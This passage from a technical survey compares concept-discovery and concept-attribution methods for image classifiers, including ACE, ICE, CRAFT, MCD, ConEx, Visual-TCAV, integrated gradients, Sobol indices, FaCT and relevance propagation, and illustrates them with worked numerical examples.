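ACE keeps at most 1,000 segments (25 clusters of 40) and discards at least six in every seven. This makes the clusters look cleaner, but Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, object that it is hard to tell how much information is lost with the discarded segments. The grey filling is another weakness, because the network was not trained on pictures of wheels in grey frames, and its activations for such a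 picture may partly reflect the frame.

ACE can also return the same concept several times. For one class, it found wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts, and Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents them differently. The clustering is a possible cause, because k-means groups points by distance rather than direction. A faint pattern at (1, 1) and a strong one at (4, 4) have the same direction but can end up in different clusters.

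### Adding up non-negative parts

ICE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, runs whole photographs of one class through the network instead of cutting them up, and treats every position in the last feature maps as a piece. With ResNet-50, 100 photographs give 100 × 7 × 7 = 4,900 rows of 2,048 activations each. NMF then finds a set of directions, and a strength for each direction in each row, that together best reproduce the rows. For a new photograph, ICE keeps the directions fixed and solves only for the strengths.

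Because ICE discards nothing, it can multiply the strengths and directions, feed the result to the rest of the network and measure what the factorisation lost. NMF also suits the data, because the activations in most convolutional networks are never negative. If only positive values represent concepts, as Zhang and colleagues assume, subtracting one concept from another has no clear meaning.

In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues criticise ICE for treating grass at the top and bottom of an image as separate concepts. This doesn't seem to follow from Zhang and colleagues' procedure. Each position is a row in the same matrix, so two patches of grass with similar activations get similar strengths on the same direction wherever they are.

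CRAFT applies NMF to square crops. It takes them from the images that the network assigned to a class, whatever their true labels, so the concepts can also explain the network's mistakes. It enlarges each crop to the input size and averages each feature map over its positions, which leaves one number per channel. Crops don't need grey filling, and many networks were trained on enlarged crops because random cropping is a common form of data augmentation.

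CRAFT's main addition is recursion. The last layers of a classifier pull all images of a class together, because the network has to separate classes there, not features within a class. Different features can therefore merge into one incoherent concept. If a concept makes no sense to the user, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops in which it is strongest and runs NMF again on their activations in an earlier layer. This splits a concept for the class "parachute", for example, into several sub-concepts.

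The share of crops selected is fixed at 10 per cent, however many contain the concept. If 40 per cent of the crops show a parachute's canopy, the second step leaves out three quarters of those. If only 2 per cent show the canopy, most of the selected crops do not show it.

Cropping also causes problems. A crop that contains a zebra's ear will usually contain some sky as well, and NMF has to separate the two by comparing many crops. A feature larger than the crop, such as the outline of the whole animal, cannot appear in one piece. According to Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, one reason concept methods fail to find what a model actually uses is that they assume concepts are limited to small patches or object parts.

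### Subspaces instead of directions

A single direction may not be enough to represent a concept whose appearance varies. Suppose a layer has three activations, and wheels seen from the side give multiples of (1, 0, 0), wheels seen from the front give multiples of (0, 1, 0), and wheels at an angle give mixtures of the two. A method limited to single directions needs two concepts to cover them. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) allows a concept to be a multi-dimensional subspace, here the plane that contains all the wheel activations.

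MCD, like ICE, treats each position in the feature maps as a piece. It finds the subspaces by expressing each piece's activations as a combination of those of as few other pieces as possible. In the example, an angled wheel is easy to build from a side view and a front view, but a patch of grass along (0, 0, 1) doesn't help. Pieces that can be built from each other form a cluster. PCA then finds the main directions within each cluster, and a rule of thumb sets how many to keep, which can differ from one concept to the next.

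MCD also defines a leftover subspace, at right angles to all the concepts, for everything they do not cover. It can then split any activation vector $a$ into parts:

$$a = a^{(1)} + a^{(2)} + \dots + a^{(r)} + a^{\perp}.$$

With "wheel" as the only concept, the vector (3, 4, 2) splits into a wheel part (3, 4, 0) and a leftover (0, 0, 2). The length of the wheel part, 5, measures how strongly the concept is present. The length does not distinguish a side view from a front view, so telling them apart requires looking at the wheel part's direction within the subspace.

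The split is unique only if no concept's subspace overlaps with the combined span of the others. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that no two subspaces overlap, which held in their experiments, but pairwise separation does not guarantee a unique split. For example, three different lines through the origin of a plane meet only at that point, yet a vector in the plane can be divided among them in infinitely many ways.

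MCD works on the cells of a coarse grid, so its concepts often appear as blocks that cut across objects. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues replace the grid with masks from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network trained to outline things in images. Their method, HU-MCD, uses the finest set of masks for each image and ignores masks that cover less than 1 per cent of the image. It then clusters the masked regions into subspaces, as MCD does.

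To avoid filling hidden pixels with grey, HU-MCD sends the mask through the network along with the image and, at each layer after the first, ignores values that depend only on hidden pixels. Grobrügge and colleagues exempt the first layer because the usual treatment of edges would blur away the shape of a tightly masked object, such as a car tyre. ResNet-50's first kernels are seven pixels wide, so they still take in a narrow band around the tyre. If a mask covers more than a quarter of the image, the method shrinks it first, because a mask of the background could otherwise reveal the outline of an animal in front of it.

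### One dictionary for all classes

ACE, ICE and CRAFT usually build a separate dictionary for each class. With 25 concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, there are 25,000 directions in a layer with 2,048 channels. Many are likely to be near-copies, such as grass found once for zebras and again for cows. Separate dictionaries also make errors especially hard to explain. When a network mistakes an ox for a dalmatian, the user wants to compare the two classes using the same concepts, but the dictionary for "ox" may have no entry that matches "spotted" in the dictionary for "dalmatian".

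PCA, NMF and MCD can also run on images of all classes together. Sparse autoencoders are a popular alternative for this purpose because they can have a very large dictionary while using only a small part of it for any one image. For an activation vector $a$, the autoencoder computes the strengths $u$ and a reconstruction $\hat a$:

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wa + b), \qquad \hat a = Vu,$$

where ReLU is the function max(0, x) that the classifier also uses. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $V$ to minimise

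$$\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j u_j$$

over many images. The second term penalises large strengths and pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how hard it pushes. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the few largest strengths. Once trained, the autoencoder needs a single pass to compute the strengths for a new image, whereas NMF has to solve a small optimisation problem each time.

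In FaCT, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use the variant that keeps only the largest strengths. Classes share late-layer concepts such as "wheel" and early-layer ones such as "yellow". FaCT computes class scores from the autoencoder's reconstruction and uses a special type of network designed to make contributions easy to trace, so it is not a post hoc method. The same kind of autoencoder can describe an ordinary trained network post hoc, but that network still computes its output from the original activations, including whatever the reconstruction missed.

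### How many concepts, and what they mean

Each of these methods needs a way to set the number of concepts, or how many can be active at once, and the choice is often arbitrary. ACE uses 25 clusters. Zhang and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 concepts per class and settled on 10 for their study with people. The choice matters more for NMF than for PCA, because adding a concept means recomputing all of them in NMF, while PCA keeps the existing directions and adds one. For example, a "stripes" concept in an NMF dictionary of ten may be split or merged with another concept when the dictionary grows to eleven.

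HU-MCD sets its number of clusters to the average number of segments per image. This avoids guessing, but the average measures how cluttered the photographs are rather than how many features the network has learned. If half the zebra photographs show grass and the other half sand, no single photograph contains all the concepts relevant to the class.

A direction needed to reproduce the activations also may not matter for the output. The squared error weights all activations equally, including those that later layers ignore. A large area of sky may get its own concept because it produces strong activations, while a weak signal that the network uses to tell two species apart may be lost in the reconstruction error. Yeh and colleagues therefore search for directions whose strengths are enough for the rest of the network to predict the correct class, with the help of a small added network. They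 also reward concepts for being close to their best-matching image patches and penalise them for resembling each other.

Even a dictionary that preserves the predictions may contain patterns nobody can name. Yeh and colleagues point out that this could be informative, since the network may rely on features people find hard to describe. ACE's incoherent clusters never ranked among the five most important for any of the 100 classes tested, but Ghorbani and colleagues allow that some may contain things the network treats as similar but people do not. Removing such clusters makes an explanation easier to understand, but also less faithful if the network uses them. Fel and colleagues also found some of CRAFT's concepts hard to label.

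### Starting from words

ConEx, the 2026 method of Elisha and colleagues, names concepts first and then searches for them in images. The language model GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class. Its list for "golden retriever" included "floppy ears", "black nose" and "wavy fur", but also "friendly expression" and "athletic build". ConEx then runs GroundedSAM on the images of the class with every attribute on the list. GroundedSAM outlines the region that matches the attribute, or returns nothing if it finds no match.

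Two filters then remove unsuitable attributes. The first requires an occurrence rate of at least 15 per cent, which means GroundedSAM must find the attribute in at least that share of the class's images. The second requires a spatial coverage of at least 20 per cent. Elisha and colleagues define coverage as the area shared by the combined regions of all the class's attributes and the region of the object, divided by the total area the two cover. GroundedSAM outlines the object when given the class name. Because coverage is a single figure for each class, it cannot be used to identify which attribute is at fault.

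The filters left 348 concepts for a dataset of 200 bird species, 189 for one of dog breeds and 3,602 for ImageNet. The bird species have fewer than two concepts each on average, unless they share some. The ImageNet figure is uncertain because the paper's comparison of thresholds lists 4,602 for the same settings. In that comparison, raising both thresholds to 40 per cent left 1,022 concepts, and lowering them to 5 and 10 per cent left 5,835.

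Naming concepts in advance avoids having to interpret collections of image patches, and the regions fit the named parts much better than squares do. But ConEx chooses the concepts without using the classifier's activations, so a different classifier for the same classes would get nearly the same list, even if it relied on entirely different features. ConEx uses the activations only afterwards, to compute a direction and attribution maps for each concept. It therefore discovers features that a language model associates with the class and that a segmentation model can find in the images.

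The coverage filter also penalises the kind of concept that makes discovery worthwhile. Given the word "basketball", GroundedSAM would probably outline the ball. Jerseys lie outside that outline, so including them in a concept would lower its coverage. Including the snow behind a husky would do the same. Elisha and colleagues see a possible benefit in aligning concepts with human ideas, because this keeps background artefacts out of explanations. If a network does rely on the background, however, this would hide the error that the user most needs to see.

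Methods that start from activations also depend on human choices. People choose the layer, the constraint and the number of concepts, and SAM's masks favour things that people would outline. Still, ACE could find the jerseys without anybody asking about them, because it grouped segments by the network's activations. In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues suggest having a captioning model describe each group of crops after the groups are formed. A group that no caption fits would stay in the explanation without a name.

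## Scoring a concept in one prediction

A concept vector describes how "striped" appears in a layer's activations, but not whether the stripes in a particular photograph affected the label the network gave it. Estimating that effect requires connecting the vector to the part of the network after that layer, most simply with a gradient.

### The slope along a concept

Kim and colleagues use the concept sensitivity,

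$$S_{c,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_c,$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of activations, $h_k$ is the rest of the network, which turns them into the logit for class $k$, and $v_c$ is the concept vector. The gradient holds one slope per activation, and the dot product combines them into the slope along the concept's direction.

Suppose a layer has a single position and two channels, $F_1$ and $F_2$, and the zebra logit is $2F_1 + F_2$. A zebra photograph with activations (3, 1) then has a logit of 7, and the gradient is (2, 1). The concept vectors, left unscaled to keep the numbers simple, are (1, 0.5) for "striped" and (0.5, 1) for "black and white". The sensitivities are 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 for "striped" and 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2 for "black and white". Adding a hundredth of the "striped" vector to the activations would raise the logit by 0.025.

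These sensitivities do not depend on the photograph. With activations of (0, 1), the first channel would contribute nothing to the logit, but the sensitivities would still be 2.5 and 2. ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps over all positions and feeds the averages into a linear layer, so the zebra logit's sensitivity to "striped" in those feature maps is also the same for every photograph, including photographs of taxis. The sensitivity describes how the logit would respond to more stripes, not how much the stripes already there contributed to it.

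In earlier layers the sensitivity does vary between images, but it can still mislead because the network is not linear. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, although the whole output is due to $x$. Even a steep slope doesn't show how far the output will rise. Moving along the concept's direction might raise it from 0.1 to 0.9 or only from 0.9 to 0.92, as Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best of both worlds*.

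Schrouff and colleagues also found a case where the sensitivity suggested the wrong concept. They trained a small network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones in noisy pictures. The bars were red or green, independently of their orientation, and the network classified every test picture correctly. Its sensitivity to colour passed a significance test in two of the three layers. The layers carried information about colour, and a network's output can have a small but consistent slope along a direction that the network hardly uses.

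### Adding up slopes along a path

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with flat regions by measuring the slope at many points instead of one. It needs a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. For a function $F$ and an input $x$, the attribution to the $i$-th input number is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

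As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the image changes in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. The integral is the average slope along this line, and the factor in front is the distance this input number moves. In the example above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is how much the output rose.

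This agreement holds in general. The attributions always satisfy

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x'),$$

a property called completeness. It follows from the chain rule: at each point on the path, the slopes times the distances add up to the rate at which $F$ is changing, and integrating that rate gives the total change.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, for a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the path. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on, attributes 0.5 to each. Both attributions satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice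 between them somewhat subjective, but argue that their own method is unique in a certain class. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they give different sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients.

The attributions also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, black pixels get an attribution of zero because their values don't change along the path, even though an animal's black stripes may matter to the prediction. Concept methods mostly avoid this particular problem by starting the path in a later layer, where black stripes produce activations of their own.

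### Applying the path to a concept vector

Schrouff and colleagues combine the two ideas in a score they call integrated conceptual sensitivity. Let $a$ be the activations of the image, $a'$ those of the baseline, and $\bar g$ the average gradient on the straight line between them. For a concept vector of length one, the score is

$$\mathrm{ICS}_{c,k} = \big((a - a')\cdot v_c\big)\,\big(\bar g \cdot v_c\big),$$

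the distance moved along the concept's direction times the average slope in that direction. If the image has not moved along "striped" at all, the score is zero however steep the slope is.

This corrected the mistake on the pictures of bars. In the four examples shown, colour scored close to zero, and orientation scored about 50 per cent for vertical bars and −50 per cent for horizontal ones. In three hand-picked photographs of zebras, the score for "striped" was higher when the animal was closer to the camera, and the score for "horse" was lower.

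Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that the new score is not complete, meaning that the concepts' scores need not add up to the change in the logit. In the example with activations of (3, 1) and a baseline of zero, the logit rises by 7. With the concept vectors scaled to length one, "striped" scores 7 and "black and white" scores 4, for a total of 11. The scores would add up to the change in the logit if the concept vectors were at right angles and spanned the layer, but vectors for related concepts usually overlap.

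Schrouff and colleagues also propose baselines made for a particular concept. One of them subtracts some amount $\lambda$ of the concept from the image's own activations, so that $a' = a - \lambda v_c$. The path then runs exactly along the concept's direction and the formula collapses to

$$\mathrm{ICS}_{c,k} = h_k(a) - h_k(a - \lambda v_c),$$

which is simply the fall in the output when that much of the concept is removed. This is quick to compute and easy to interpret, but the user has to choose $\lambda$. In the two-channel example, doubling $\lambda$ doubles the score.

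A different problem is that a noisy concept vector can make the scores very small. In larger networks with few example pictures, they could shrink to less than 0.1 per cent. Schrouff and colleagues suspected that this happens because too many directions can separate a few pictures in a space with many dimensions. By one of their formulas, the score for the last layer of a two-class network with a neutral baseline equals the change in probability multiplied by the squared cosine of the angle between the concept vector and the class's weights. If noise reduces that cosine to 0.1, the score is only a hundredth of the change. They obtained better results by adding flipped and recoloured copies of the example pictures.

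### Visual-TCAV from the vector to the score

De Santis and colleagues first posted Visual-TCAV in 2024 and have since revised it. The method also uses integrated gradients but combines them with a map of where the concept occurs in the photograph.

The method starts from a difference of means and averages it over all positions in the layer. The result is the pooled vector, which has one weight $p^c_i$ per feature map and no information about position. A positive weight means that the map tends to be more active for concept pictures than for random ones. For a new photograph with feature maps $F_i$, the concept map is

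$$M^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i p^c_i F_i\Big),$$

computed separately at every position.

The raw values have no natural scale, so the method compares them with typical values from the example pictures. It computes a map for each concept picture and summarises it by the contraharmonic mean, the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values, which gives more weight to strong activations. The median of these summaries is the upper bound $u^c$. The random pictures give a lower bound $\ell^c$ in the same way. Values outside the bounds move to the nearer bound, and the normalised map is

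$$\hat M^c = \frac{\mathrm{clip}(M^c, \ell^c, u^c) - \ell^c}{u^c - \ell^c}.$$

With bounds of 1 and 5, for example, a raw value of 4 becomes 0.75, and anything above 5 becomes 1. The bounds come from the concept rather than the photograph, so a photograph without stripes can have a map that is zero everywhere.

The map doesn't depend on any class. To connect it to one, Visual-TCAV computes integrated gradients of the class logit with respect to every activation in the layer, starting from a baseline of zero activations. De Santis and colleagues found that the choice of baseline had little effect on how images ranked. Replacing the zeros with average activations or random noise gave average rank correlations of at least 0.96, although the scores themselves changed more in the deepest layers. They approximated the integral with 300 steps, but 20 gave nearly identical results.

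The method then discards all negative attributions and rescales the rest:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}{}^k = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{IG}^k)}{\sum \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{IG}^k)}\,\Delta\hat z_k.$$

Here $\Delta\hat z_k$ is the rise in the logit of class $k$ from the baseline to the photograph, divided by the largest rise among all classes. The rescaled attributions therefore sum to 1 for the class whose logit rose most, which is usually the predicted class.

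The pooled vector also loses its negative entries, and dividing by the largest entry gives weights $\hat p^c_i$ between 0 and 1. The concept attribution is the weighted sum over channels, masked by the concept map and added up over positions:

$$a_{c,k} = \sum_{\text{positions}} \hat M^c \sum_i \hat p^c_i\, \widehat{\mathrm{IG}}{}^k_i.$$

In the two-channel example, integrated gradients attributes 2 × 3 = 6 to the first channel and 1 × 1 = 1 to the second. Suppose the concept map is 1 for both concepts and zebra is the class with the largest rise, so $\Delta\hat z_k = 1$. The rescaled attributions are 6/7 and 1/7.

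| Concept | Weights | Sensitivity | Concept attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1 × 6/7 + 0.5 × 1/7 ≈ 0.93 |
| Black and white | (0.5, 1) | 2.0 | 0.5 × 6/7 + 1 × 1/7 ≈ 0.57 |

The concepts' attributions differ more than their sensitivities because the first channel is three times as active as the second. If the activations were (0, 1) and everything else stayed the same, the sensitivities would not change, but the attributions would be 0.5 and 1, so "black and white" would rank first.

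The two attributions sum to 1.5, although the normalised rise in the logit is only 1. Both concepts put weight on both channels, so the same activation counts towards each of them. De Santis and colleagues state that the scores are not additive, because concepts such as "car" and "wheel" overlap. An attribution of 0.57 therefore does not leave 0.43 for everything else. Testing a near-synonym of "striped" as a third concept would add about 0.93 to the total without revealing anything new about the network.

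Dividing by the largest weight also raises the scores of concepts whose weights are spread evenly across channels. A concept with equal weights on both channels would score 1, more than either of the others, because both weights become 1 after the division. A vague concept that activates many channels about equally may get a high attribution for that reason alone, so it is risky to rank very different concepts by small differences in score.

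In De Santis and colleagues' example of an ox labelled "dalmatian", the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the logit. This is good evidence that the network's response to spots supported the wrong label in this photograph, and a sensitivity could not have provided that evidence. But "black and white" might also have scored more than half if they had tested it. The score also does not imply that painting over the spots would halve the logit or change the network's output to "ox". Testing that would require editing the picture and running the network again.

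### What positive scores leave out

De Santis and colleagues keep only positive attributions because they are interested in evidence that supports the class. This makes the scores easier to read, but it hides how much evidence counted against the class. If the zebra logit were $2F_1 - 5F_2$ instead, activations of (3, 1) would give contributions of 6 from the first channel and −5 from the second, for a logit of only 1. Removing the negative contribution and rescaling the rest would give the first channel the full score of 1. It would get the same score if the second channel had no effect, provided that zebra had the largest rise in both cases.

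Someone may need to know which concepts count as evidence against a class, and a list of positive scores would leave them out. *CE-FAM* (2025) describes a method that keeps the sign of each contribution and lists the concepts with the largest absolute contributions. For the class "indigo bunting", a blue songbird, one of these was "yellow", a trait of the goldfinch, with a large negative contribution. This makes sense for a network that has to tell small birds apart by colour. The paper evaluates this result only by inspection, because there is no record of true contributions to check it against.

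Visual-TCAV can recover some of this information if the user also computes attributions for the competing class, since "yellow" should support "goldfinch". For a network with a single output for two classes, De Santis and colleagues use the negated logit as the other class's score, so evidence against one class counts as evidence for the other. With a thousand classes, the user must guess which competing class matters, and a concept can lower one logit without raising any other.

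Keeping the sign would still not account for a label that depends on something being absent. De Santis and colleagues trained one of their test networks on pictures with printed letters, and it output "zebra" for any picture without the letters that marked the other two classes. When a letter is absent, its channels are at or near zero, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline attributes nothing to an activation of zero.

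### Changing the concept and running the network again

Another approach is to remove or weaken a concept and measure what happens to the output. ConEx does this in one of its steps. It builds a concept map much like Visual-TCAV's, but instead of integrated gradients it uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the activations at each layer. Sundararajan and colleagues had objected to that technique because it can give different attributions for two networks that compute exactly the same function. Elisha and colleagues then weight each concept by

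$$w_{c,k} = \frac{p_k(x) - p_k(x \setminus c)}{p_k(x)},$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Here $p_k(x \setminus c)$ is the probability of the class after the region where the concept map is above its average has been set to zero. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2 gives a weight of 0.75. If removing the region raises the probability, the weight is negative, so this step can register evidence against the class.

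The weight measures how much the output changes when a region is removed, so it reflects everything in that region, not only the concept. "Striped" and "black and white" occupy the same part of a zebra, so removing either removes both, and they get almost the same weight. Because the weight is a difference in probability, it also makes large effects look small when the network is confident. In a network with two classes, a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 gives a weight of only 0.009, although the difference between the two logits shrinks by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6.

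CRAFT changes the concepts inside the network instead, which separates concepts that share a region. It has already described the activations as a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by a strength. It now draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every concept, multiplies the strengths by these numbers, adds the directions up again and runs the rest of the network on the result. After many draws, it computes the total Sobol index of each concept $i$:

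$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

where $Y$ is the output, $M_i$ is the random number for concept $i$ and $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the others. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when every other concept is held fixed and only concept $i$ varies. If the network ignores the concept, the index is zero.

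In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues say they avoid gradients mainly because of noise, and they expect gradients to become less reliable the further a layer is from the output. The index also includes interactions between concepts. Suppose the output is $M_1M_2$, which is high only when stripes and a mane are both present. Each concept has an index of 4/7, or about 0.57. The two indices sum to more than 1 because the interaction counts towards both.

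A Sobol index has no sign, however, so it doesn't distinguish a concept that strongly lowers the zebra logit from one that strongly raises it. Sampling also takes a lot of computation with a large dictionary. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues computed Sobol indices for dictionaries of 8,192 to 16,384 concepts, they needed more than 32,000 runs per image, even after reducing the number of samples to an eighth of CRAFT's usual setting.

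### When the formulas agree

CRAFT uses Sobol indices to rank concepts for a whole class, but they can also be calculated for the concept strengths in a single image. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues showed that the same is true of importance scores in general. If $u$ holds the strengths in one image and the columns of $V$ are the concept directions, the rest of the network computes $h_k(Vu)$. Any method that attributes an output to pixels can therefore attribute it to the entries of $u$. For example, the gradient with respect to $u_i$ is the concept sensitivity, which equals the gradient with respect to the activations times the direction $v_i$. They derived seven further scores, including one from integrated gradients and one from occlusion, which sets a single strength to zero and measures the fall in the output.

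These scores generally differ, but the relation between them is simple in the penultimate layer, where the logit is a linear function of the activations. If $w$ holds the class's weights and $b$ is a constant, then

$$z_k = \sum_i u_i\,(v_i \cdot w) + b.$$

Each concept contributes its strength times a fixed slope, independently of the other concepts. Occlusion, the gradient multiplied by the strength, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero all return exactly this product. RISE, which averages the output over random masks, ranks the concepts in the same order.

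The plain gradient and the Sobol index can rank concepts differently. In the example below, the contributions sum to 3, and each concept's Sobol index is its squared contribution divided by the sum of the squared contributions.

| Concept | Strength | Slope | Contribution | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.29 |
| Mane | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Spotted | 2 | −4 | −8 | 0.51 |

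"Mane" has the highest gradient, which means the logit would rise fastest if there were more of it. "Striped" has the highest contribution, which means it raised the logit most in this image. "Spotted" has the highest Sobol index, which means it makes the logit vary most in either direction. All three rankings are correct, but they measure different things.

A deletion test removes concepts in order of claimed importance. Fel and colleagues proved that any score that orders concepts by their contributions is optimal in this test on this layer. The table shows why. Removing "striped" first lowers the logit from 3 to −3, the largest fall possible, while removing "spotted" first raises it to 11.

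The theorem makes the more computationally intensive formulas unnecessary in the penultimate layer, where a multiplication gives the same result as an integral. But it applies to the logit computed from $Vu$, and the network's real logit also depends on whatever the dictionary failed to reproduce. The theorem also assumes that the concepts are worth scoring. CRAFT has a recursive step because features of the same class tend to merge in the last layers, so concepts may be hardest to tell apart in the layer where their contributions are easiest to calculate. In earlier layers the network is no longer linear, and the formulas can give different contributions.

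### Making the contributions add up

A score that divides the logit completely among concepts would be easier to interpret than a set of overlapping attributions. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) comes close to this for an ordinary ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. For one photograph, its method splits a logit of 19.7 into concept contributions, a baseline of nearly zero, a correction and an unexplained remainder of 0.28, or about 1.4 per cent. Individual parts may still be unreliable, since the paper reports that the directions were imperfectly trained and that including the correction sometimes changed the sign of a concept's total contribution.

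FaCT, the method of Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, removes the remainder by changing the network. It uses B-cos layers, which have no added constants. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the products. A B-cos unit does the same with a weight vector of length one, then multiplies the sum by a power of the cosine between the weights and the input, so it responds strongly only to inputs that match its weights. With the first power, weights of (0.6, 0.8) and an input of (4, 3) give a sum of 4.8 and a cosine of 0.96, so the output is 4.608.

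Multiplying the weights by the cosine gives effective weights of (0.576, 0.768) for this input. Multiplying each effective weight by its input value gives contributions of 2.304 and 2.304, which add up exactly to the output. Likewise, a whole stack of such layers multiplies the input by a single matrix $\tilde W$, which is different for each image.

FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder, also without constants, between two of these layers, and the rest of the network receives only the autoencoder's reconstruction. The logit is therefore

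$$z_k = \sum_j \sum_{\text{positions}} \tilde W_{k,j}\,u_j,$$

where $u_j$ is the strength of concept $j$ at a position. The inner sum is the contribution of concept $j$, and the contributions of all concepts add up to the logit with nothing left over. In one picture of a school bus, for example, a concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3 per cent of the logit. In a picture of basketball that the network had labelled "volleyball", concepts for balls, jerseys, sports shirts and limbs contributed to both logits, which helps explain the confusion.

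Even when the contributions sum exactly to the output, they do not show what the output would be without a concept. In the small example, each input contributes 2.304, but setting the second input to zero lowers the output from 4.608 to 1.44, a fall of 3.168, because the effective weights change along with the input. The contributions describe only the original calculation, so predicting the output without a concept requires running the network again. They may also be hard to understand. In some layers, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a few concepts that contributed to every decision, and they suggest that these represent the average activations.

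Parchami-Araghi and colleagues started from B-cos networks already trained on ImageNet, kept their weights fixed and trained only the autoencoders. Adding an autoencoder reduced accuracy by less than 3 per cent in every layer and architecture they report, and one network took 108 to 112 seconds to process ImageNet's 50,000 validation images instead of 104. These figures compare FaCT with the same B-cos network without an autoencoder, so they do not include any loss of accuracy or speed from using B-cos layers.

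The larger limitation is that the explanation applies only to the new network. An ordinary ResNet-50 does not compute its output from an autoencoder's reconstruction. Its layers also contain constants, and the part of the logit that comes from these constants belongs to no concept. A hospital that wants to know why its existing classifier flagged a scan could train a FaCT model for the same task and get an exact account of the FaCT model's output. But the two models might rely on different features even if they gave every scan the same label, so the account would not explain the existing classifier.

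## Tracing a concept back to image regions

In a zoo photograph, a high score for "striped" could come from the zebra's coat or from the bars of the fence behind it. A user who sees only the score can't tell which. If the score came from the bars, the network might also output "zebra" for a donkey in the same enclosure.

A concept map, such as Visual-TCAV's, shows where the activations match "striped". Users also need to know whether the zebra logit depends on stripes, but the map looks the same either way. Another family of methods starts from the class score and traces it back through the network.

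### Sharing out the score

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divide a class score among the pixels by working backwards one layer at a time. The part of the score that a unit receives is its relevance, where a unit is a single number in a layer's activations. At the start, the logit holds all the relevance. Each unit then shares its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. An input $i$ with activation $a_i$ and weight $w_{ij}$ contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to unit $j$ and receives

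$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_h z_{hj}}\,R_j.$$

An input that feeds several units adds up what it receives from each.

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 10 and three inputs with activations 3, 1 and 2 and weights 2, 1 and −1. The inputs contribute 6, 1 and −2, which sum to 5. They receive relevance in proportion to these contributions, so they get 12, 2 and −4. The last input gets negative relevance because it lowered the unit's activation. The three amounts sum to the unit's relevance of 10, a property called conservation.

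Conservation does not determine how to divide the relevance. Bach and colleagues define the method as a set of constraints that many rules satisfy, and they give an example of a bad rule. Dividing the relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution would give the inputs 6.67, 1.11 and 2.22. These values still add up to 10, but the input with a negative contribution would appear to support the unit.

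*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) cites proofs that the basic rule gives exactly the gradient multiplied by the input in networks built only from linear layers, ReLU and max-pooling. The rule's output therefore contains the gradient's noise, which is why researchers have proposed so many other rules.

### Following one channel to the pixels

Achtibat and colleagues added a filter to this procedure and called the result concept relevance propagation (CRP). To trace one channel, they propagate relevance from the class logit down to the channel's layer, set the relevance of every other channel there to zero, and continue to the pixels. In the filtered layer, the rule becomes

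$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_h z_{hj}}\,\delta_j\,R_j,$$

where $\delta_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ belongs to the chosen channel and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the zebra logit is 7, and a layer has three channels with relevances of 5 for stripes, 3 for grass and −1 for wire mesh. If the filter passes only the stripes channel, a relevance of 5 reaches the pixels, and the map shows how it is spread over them. One calculation therefore gives both the concept's contribution and its location. The maps for the three channels add up to the ordinary heatmap, in which a pixel may look unimportant because its positive relevance through one channel cancels its negative relevance through another.

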